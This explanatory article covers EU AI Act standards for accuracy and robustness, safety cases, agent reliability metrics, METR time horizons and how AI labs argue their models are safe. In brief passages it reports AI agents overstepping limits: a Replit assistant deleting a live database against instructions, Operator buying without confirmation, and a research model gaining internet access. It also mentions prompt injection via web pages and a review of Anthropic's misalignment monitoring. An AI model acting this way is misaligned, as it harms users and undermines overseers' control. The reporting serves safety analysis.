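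*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects. Lawmakers deliberately left much of the detail for technical standards to supply.

### What a harmonised standard does

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission requests in support of a law. For the AI Act, the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its electrical counterpart, CENELEC, develop these standards through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. National standards bodies comment on each draft and vote on the final text. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

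After that, providers who follow the standard get a "presumption of conformity". Unless authorities can prove otherwise, they have to assume that these providers' systems meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An annex to each standard lists these requirements. Providers may ignore the standard, but then they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

The European Commission says in its guidance that the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. In a reply that the European Ombudsman published, the Commission went further and described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". The guidance is closer to the law, since authorities can still rebut the presumption. But a vague standard makes this difficult. If a standard lets providers choose any threshold, an authority that thinks a 20% miss rate is too high has to prove it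 without being able to cite a limit in the standard.

The Commission sent its request, M/593, to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023. It asked for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

The request leaves out the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, but the standards should cover high-risk systems built on such models.

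CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025, and an extended deadline in August 2025. In October 2025 they agreed to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The process has also drawn criticism for its secrecy, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

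### Where the standards stand

In early December 2026, only the standard on quality management gave a presumption of conformity.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, in public enquiry from 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | In preparation |
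| EN 18229-5 (planned number) | Robustness | In preparation |

EN 18286 covers how a provider sets up, runs and maintains its quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies to every sector. Digital Policy Alert records the decision that brought it into force. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, not Article 15. A company can therefore have the presumption of conformity for its quality management system without having shown how often its product is wrong.

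The cybersecurity draft closely follows the list of attacks in paragraph 5. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, it also provides objective criteria for deciding whether a security measure achieves its goal. Those criteria could define much of what "appropriate" means, provided they specify the attacker and how often an attack may succeed.

A single draft standard, prEN 18229-2, originally covered both accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from Serbia's standards body, describes "high-level horizontal requirements", which apply across sectors, and a method for adapting them to particular uses. Comments on that draft closed on 6 January 2026, and the committee has since split accuracy and robustness into separate parts. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July Part 2 of the series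 was about transparency. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, from the German standards body, lists robustness as Part 5, with a project start date of 4 August 2026. DIN's project on accuracy, Part 4, started the same day.

Until these standards are ready, providers have to rely on more general documents. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published non-binding guides to accuracy and robustness, but these still refer readers to prEN 18229-2. The robustness standard that CEN and CENELEC have already adopted, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, gives an overview of methods but sets no pass marks.

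### Should the standard contain numbers?

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, set out its expectations for the drafters in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). It accepts that a standard may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Providers would then choose their own, but the standard should require them to show that their choices are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". A document that contains only recommendations can't support a presumption of conformity. The requirements also have to be clear and verifiable, and those for robustness should define the conditions under which providers test.

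There are good reasons not to set one numerical threshold for every sector. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter should let through almost nothing harmful, even if it blocks many good videos. A shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves. Even similar products can need different tests. Researchers tested a kidney cancer classifier against attacks on its images, and tested a tuberculosis classifier by training it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and trying it on American ones.

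Tamponi and colleagues doubt that horizontal standards are enough on their own. They say it is "hardly feasible" to write standards that are both general and specific enough to use, as the Joint Research Centre wants, and warn that very general ones could lead to superficial compliance. M/593 itself requests concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options. Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping shared principles in a general standard and adding standards for each domain, with a regularly updated collection of tests and benchmarks.

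The AI audit catalogue from TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, is firmer because it requires a minimum performance within a statistically defined application domain. The definition covers which kinds of case can occur and how often, which gives an error limit a definite meaning. A product that performed below the minimum would fail even if the provider's records were perfect.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because a general standard can provide a method for calculating numbers without listing them. IEC 61508 contains no figure for any particular pressure vessel, but engineers can use its method to derive one from a tolerable rate of deaths. An AI standard could use the same method for medical devices and lifts.

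Setting a number would be much harder for hiring software. There is no accepted rate of unfair rejections, and employers seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Providers also assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses, including hiring. If the standard only asks them to justify a threshold, the company that writes the justification also judges it, at least until an authority investigates. The worry about paperwork is therefore most serious where numbers are hardest to set.

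### Turning one clause into a test

Paragraph 4's demand that systems be "as resilient as possible" to inconsistencies in their environment could apply to the tuberculosis software, because hospitals use different X-ray machines. With illustrative numbers, a checkable version might read:

> On X-rays from each scanner model named in the instructions, the software shall miss no more than 5% of patients with tuberculosis. The provider shall show this with 95% confidence on a random sample of patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. An unreadable image counts as a miss unless the software refers the patient to a doctor. The software shall refer no more than 10% of healthy patients. The provider shall repeat the test after every update.

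The zero-failure rule requires the provider to test the software on 59 patients with tuberculosis for each scanner model and miss none. Software that misses 1% of patients with tuberculosis would fail that test 45% of the time. A test with 181 patients and up to four misses allowed gives the same confidence, and the same software would pass it about 96% of the time. But if one person in 100 has the disease, finding 181 patients takes about 18,000 X-rays per scanner model.

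Article 15 specifies almost none of the choices in this requirement. For each one, a provider could have chosen a weaker option and still argued that it fits the article's wording.

| Choice | In the example | A weaker choice |
|---|---|---|
| What has to stay stable | The share of sick patients missed | Overall accuracy, which is 99% for software that finds nobody |
| What changes | Scanner model and hospital | A little added image noise |
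| How to combine results | Each scanner model must pass | An average: missing 30% on one of ten equally common models and 2% on the rest gives 4.8% |
| Limit | 5% | 20%, with a written justification |
| Certainty | 95% confidence | No stated confidence |
| Test data | New hospitals | Unused images from the training hospitals |

Even the stricter version doesn't fully capture "as resilient as possible". Software that misses 5% of patients can pass even if the provider could have made it miss fewer. To cover that phrase, the requirement would also have to make the provider test alternative designs and explain why it rejected any that missed fewer patients. An assessor could check that record but might not notice a better design that the provider never tried.

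## Safety cases, and their use for general-purpose models

In a safety case, developers explain in writing why they think a product's requirements, test results, proofs and training records show that it is safe. An assessor may have all of this evidence and still not know whether it does, so the explanation lets other people check the reasoning as well as the records. Engineers have used safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. AI companies have recently begun to write similar arguments for general-purpose models, but these models lack several things that engineers took for granted in the older cases.

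### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the software misses no more than 5% of patients with tuberculosis". Evidence is a record that supports the claim, such as the log of a test in which the software missed four of 181 patients. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the reason is that the 181 patients were a random sample of the patients hospitals will screen.

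The argument is the easiest part to leave out. If the hospital that supplied the patients treats unusually advanced cases, the log is still accurate, but the claim no longer follows from it. Someone who reads only the log can't notice this.

In a safety case, developers break the main claim into smaller and smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. They usually draw the result as a tree, often in a standard style called Goal Structuring Notation.

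### The stages of AMLAS

The best-known guide to writing this kind of argument for a learned component is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. The safety case for SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, follows it. Each of the six stages in AMLAS produces one piece of the argument.

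| Stage | What the developers have to show | Example for pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Which part of the system's safety depends on the component | It must recognise a pedestrian less than four seconds from collision |
| 2. Requirements | That measurable requirements capture this duty | Limits on missed pedestrians and false alarms |
| 3. Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Pedestrians of every listed type, at every listed distance |
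| 4. Learning | That the choice of model and training was sound | Results on test data kept within the development team |
| 5. Verification | That the finished model meets its requirements | Results on data the development team never used |
| 6. Deployment | That the model still works inside the complete system, which can tolerate its errors | Simulated drives, plus monitors for bad inputs |

Developers often have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if verification shows that the network misses road workers, they add examples of road workers to the data and repeat every later stage.

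One branch of the resulting argument might run like this, using the illustrative pedestrian requirement:

- **Main claim:** within its operational design domain (ODD), the component misses the pedestrian in no more than 2 of 10,000 encounters.
- **Argument:** the component will do as well in service as in a random sample of encounters from the ODD, as long as neither the component nor the conditions change.
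- **First supporting claim:** the testers drew the encounters at random from the ODD. The evidence is their sampling plan and a comparison with traffic records.
- **Second supporting claim:** the component passed 15,000 encounters without a failure. The evidence is the test log.
- **Third supporting claim:** the network in the car is the one the testers used. The evidence is a matching digital fingerprint of the weights.
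- **Fourth supporting claim:** the car does not drive itself outside the ODD. The evidence is a test of the monitor that checks for fog and darkness.

Suppose someone discovers that all 15,000 encounters took place in summer. The second claim is still true, but the first is false, so the main claim is unsupported until the team tests in winter. Without the written argument, the team might not have connected the season of the tests with the claim about the car.

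Small doubts add up in a long argument. If the main claim depends on all four supporting claims, and the developers are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 81% sure that all four hold, assuming the doubts are independent. With 100 claims and 99% certainty about each, they can be only about 37% sure that all of them hold.

### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for products, such as driverless cars, that operate without human supervision. Underwriters Laboratories, a safety organisation, first published it in 2020. The standard requires developers to produce a safety case and to have independent assessors check it.

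The standard contains long lists of topics and known pitfalls that the safety case has to address, from unusual pedestrians to faulty maintenance. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate, a minimum test mileage or a preferred design. Developers can leave out some topics if they explain why, but others are compulsory. An assessor can therefore fail a safety case for ignoring a topic, which is more than the EU AI Act's "appropriate level" of robustness allows. As in the other standards, developers largely decide what level of safety is sufficient.

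UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking their claims after the product goes on sale, using measurements called safety performance indicators. For example, a safety case might include the claim that the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian no more than once in 100,000 kilometres. If the fleet does so twice as often, the claim is false even if nobody was hurt, and the developers have to find out why.

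### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

In 2011 Nancy Leveson, who had co-run the experiment on independently written programs, argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. She reasoned that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so, whereas in hazard analysis they look for ways it could hurt someone. She also pointed out that nobody had carefully compared safety cases with other approaches to see which worked better.

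The usual example of a failed safety case is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and others had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. It was supposed to identify this kind of danger.

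In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who had led an independent review, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. But the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about another 30% unclassified.

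Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from starting with the conclusion that the system is safe. The Nimrod accident therefore supports Leveson's criticism only in part. It shows that a safety case can hide a hazard when the people writing it are complacent, but complacent engineers can also do a bad hazard analysis.

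Engineers have proposed several remedies. The simplest is to write doubts, which engineers call defeaters, into the argument. Next to the claim that the test encounters were a random sample, the team might record "unless they all took place in summer". Someone then has to disprove the doubt, fix the problem or openly accept the remaining risk.

Another remedy is independent challenge, in which outsiders try to find flaws in the argument. Appointing an independent adviser doesn't guarantee this. The Nimrod project had one, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported signing off the work without having read BAE Systems' reports.

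Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby combined these ideas in an approach they call Assurance 2.0. They allow only a few kinds of step in an argument and require a stated justification for each. Developers search for defeaters and may also build a case for the opposite conclusion. They should stop only when they can't think of any credible new information that would change the decision.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to weigh evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a team claims that its component fails in no more than one encounter in 1,000, and a critic suspects that the true rate is one in 100. A component at the claimed limit would pass 100 encounters without a failure 90% of the time. A component with the suspected rate would still do so 37% of the time, so a clean run is only weak evidence for the claim. With 1,000 encounters, a clean run is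 more than 8,000 times as likely for the better component. By the same reasoning, a certificate that every applicant receives provides no evidence.

### Four premises that go missing

These methods work best for a product with a known use in a known setting. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, can write a poem or a computer program. An agent, which is a model with access to tools, can also send emails, edit files or spend money. For these systems, four premises of the older safety cases are missing or much weaker.

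**A bounded operating domain.** An agent can encounter any web page, program or instruction, and nobody can list these in advance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this leaves no fixed distribution of demands over which to calculate a failure rate. Testers can still run an agent 15,000 times, but they can't claim that the runs are a random sample of its future work. Companies sometimes add limits later. Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after the chatbot became hostile or declared its love for users in long conversations.

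Engineers design a brake for one fixed function, but developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training it. It can also be unclear what counts as a failure. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, a customer-service agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the real customer, so nothing went wrong, but an impostor could have used the same shortcut.

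Lee and colleagues add that many AI tasks have no agreed right answers to test against. For these tasks, developers often argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. But those people or that software may never have been certified as safe, so the comparison can't show that the risk is acceptable.

Hazard analysis starts from what a system does and where it operates, so a system with an open-ended function has an open-ended list of hazards. An attacker can add to the list by hiding instructions in a page that an AI agent reads. Accidents are also hard to foresee. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without asking for the confirmation it was supposed to get. Both hazards are obvious in hindsight, but a list of the hazards from every tool an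 agent might use would never be finished.

**A stable version.** A company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when the model changes, which can happen without notice, according to Lee and colleagues. The product's developers can't check the weights against a fingerprint if they never see them, so the third claim in the pedestrian argument has no equivalent.

Safety cases also go out of date in other fields when systems change. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that automatically rebuilds parts of an argument when the results supporting them change. In their full scheme, a monitor would also reopen a claim when a robot's sensor data contradicted an assumption behind that claim, and engineers would see which claims an update had made invalid or uncertain. They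 demonstrated only the design stage, on a robot that inspects nuclear stores. They could model that robot's behaviour mathematically, with fixed radiation limits at which it slows down or stops. Nobody has a comparable model of a language model's behaviour, so it would be much harder to work out which claims a new version affects.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University accept that nobody can yet calculate an agent's reliability in the classical sense. Instead, they identified qualities that aviation, nuclear power, road vehicles and other industries all demand, and developed twelve metrics, in four groups, to measure those qualities in agents.

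Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

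The table shows what each group measures and the range of scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where 1 is best. The scores are averages over both sets of tasks.

| Group | How the researchers measured it | Scores of the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, the steps taken and the cost | 0.69 to 0.84 |
| Robustness | Reworded the task, changed data formats or made tools fail, then compared accuracy with the normal runs | 0.84 to 0.99 |
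| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then checked whether it had succeeded | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Had another model look for broken rules and rate the harm | 0.77 to 1.00 |

For each task, the consistency of the results is

(2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because it is perfectly consistent. Most agents scored poorly. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in different orders. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

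Agents performed well despite broken tools and changed data formats, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the task. This is worrying for a product that takes instructions from the public.

Newer models estimated their overall success rate much better than older ones, but for many of them, stated confidence still didn't indicate which particular tasks they had got wrong. One metric compares every success with every failure and measures how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent, which completed 80% of its tasks, scored only 0.54, so a company could hardly use its stated confidence to decide which answers a person should check.

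The combined predictability score is 1 minus the average squared error of the agent's confidence. An agent that reported 50% confidence after every task would score 0.75, and nine of the 15 agents scored lower.

Newer models also broke fewer rules. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations. But tests of this size can't support a strong safety claim. Even if an agent broke no rules in five runs of all 26 airline tasks, the zero-failure rule would exclude only violation rates above about one in 44. This calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not.

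Reliability has improved much less than accuracy over two years. Princeton University reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable. An agent's reliability can also depend heavily on the task. Princeton's *Agent* pages list GPT-5.5's consistency as 0.61 on one set of tasks and 0.84 on the other.

Part of the difference between reliability and accuracy comes from how reliability is scored. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare disaster. The least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.69 for reliability, partly because it failed consistently. A score that starts that high has less room to rise. Even allowing for this, the most accurate agent improved less in reliability than in accuracy. It closed about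 half of the gap between the least accurate agent's reliability score and a perfect score, compared with about three quarters of the corresponding gap in accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, which is a reason not to rely on improving accuracy alone. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that a model always fails, but they can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time. The researchers agree that a model that always succeeded would also be perfectly reliable, but argue that current models are far from perfect.

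The study has other limits. The researchers used one set-up for each set of tasks, and developers have released stronger models since then. The researchers also had to fix the GAIA test before publishing the final results, because agents could find the answers in a file or on the web. Engineers don't face this problem when they test a brake, but anyone who cites an agent's test score in a safety case should show that the agent couldn't look up the answers.

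### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures what they can do by the length of the tasks they complete. It asks skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that these lengths describe how difficult a task is for people, not how long the model works on it.

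The horizon is much shorter when a higher success rate is required. METR estimated in May 2026 that the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A year earlier, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's 80% figure as 25 minutes.

Safety engineers usually need much more than 80%. Even the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, requires at least 90%. A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

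success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Horizons of 12 hours and an hour and a half give *b* = 2/3. The table extends that curve to higher success rates and compares them with the limits for safeguards.

| Success rate | Task length | Safety integrity level with this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | None |
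| 80% | 1.5 hours | None |
| 90% | 27 minutes | SIL 1 |
| 99% | 44 seconds | SIL 2 |
| 99.9% | 1.4 seconds | SIL 3 |

The last three task lengths are illustrative rather than measured. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The comparison is also strict, because a safety integrity level limits only dangerous failures, and most failed software tasks hurt nobody. It still shows why a model that can do a day and a half of skilled work might be unsuitable for a one-minute job that must be done correctly.

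Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizons double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. If so, in about 11 months models will reach an 80% success rate on tasks they now complete half the time. Reaching 99% would take about three years, if the curve in the table is right.

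The exact time horizons are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, because METR's older tasks had become too easy to measure it well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time barely changed, but that errors in the human times could put the horizons off by more than a factor of two in either direction. Some successes also aren't genuine. Metavert reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes.

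METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they have clear instructions and a computer can usually check the result. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measurements with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length of task that models could complete was 33 times the length at OpenAI and 41 times the length at Google. This is one commentator's calculation, and the companies may define tasks and success differently. But safety engineers would expect this kind of gap between a test and a different operating environment.

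A model with an 80% success rate may also fail consistently on some tasks and never on others, rather than one time in five on each. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could identify the first third in advance could trust the model with those tasks. Identifying them would require either good records of similar work or a model that can predict when it is likely to fail, which many of the agents in the Princeton study couldn't do.

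### How laboratories use safety arguments

OpenAI describes its new safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before the model goes on sale. Separate reviews suit safety cases because each move changes who uses the model and what it can reach, so an argument that held at one stage may not hold at the next.

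After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused the training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, and then introduced these rules. It has since set up a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An assessor can test that claim by timing it, much like the claim that a valve opens within two seconds, but there is no comparable test for a claim that a model will never try to get around its restrictions.

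Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes risk reports that serve a similar purpose. In one of them, it argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) in its models was low as of July 2026. METR examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026.

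METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

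METR therefore accepted the claim but not all of the argument for it. The difference matters because a well-aligned model may stay safe as it becomes more capable, while the argument that a model can't do much damage weakens with every improvement. At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons would have grown about 2.6 times between July and December 2026, so a conclusion that was right in July may need new evidence by December.

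METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's way of weighing evidence is meant to reveal this weakness. If the tests would probably have given reassuring results even for a dangerous model, those results are weak evidence that this one is safe.

Outside reviewers can challenge a laboratory's argument only if they see the evidence, and the public may still have to take the reviewers' word for it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material.

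Aircraft makers keep much of their evidence secret too, but they have to show it to a regulator that can refuse to let the aircraft fly. METR can publish a critical review but can't stop a release.

### Does the method carry over?

Lee and colleagues think safety cases can work for general-purpose models if developers change what goes into them. Developers would test a model to discover what it can do, instead of breaking a fixed specification into parts, and would continuously update the case as they learn more. They could claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that it stays within a limit, or that it adds little risk compared with existing tools. Regulators or accredited outsiders would check the case.

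A safety case can do without some of the missing premises if it claims that the model lacks an ability. If a model can't help anyone break into a computer network even when experts try hard to make it do so, the developers don't need to list every conversation in which someone might ask it to. But they do have to show that their experts tried hard enough, and that result no longer supports the claim once the model improves.

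More sceptical readers can point out that engineers in older industries could often connect a safety case to a number, such as one dangerous failure in a million hours, because they knew what the system did and under which conditions. Without that knowledge, a safety case for a general-purpose model can be well organised and still not show how likely a disaster is. It may also persuade people more than it should, as the Nimrod's did. Rabanser and colleagues take a middle position, presenting their metrics as a first step and arguing that researchers should keep measuring agents while they work out formal definitions of failure and operating conditions.

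Engineers can also judge the use of a model one piece of work at a time, without settling whether the model is safe in general. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) proposes deciding for each piece whether AI may take part, how someone will check the result and what happens if the evidence is too weak. Tan tried this on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 pieces of work. An AI model wrote the program that generates the part's geometry, and the geometry had to pass 23 fixed checks before use. Conventional software calculated the stresses, which looked acceptable. Tan had not shown that they were accurate enough, however, so the process left an engineer to decide whether to accept them instead of recording a pass.

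This was one demonstration by the method's own author, and it didn't show that the whole process was safe. But the method restores much of what a safety case needs. Each piece of work has a defined function and stated conditions, and fixed checks don't depend on which version of the model produced the result. The insurance company's letter-reading assistant could have a similar safety case, with ordinary code limiting which records it can open.

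A laboratory can't narrow its own argument in this way. Its customers will use the model for purposes it hasn't thought of, and any of those uses could cause the harms it most wants to rule out.
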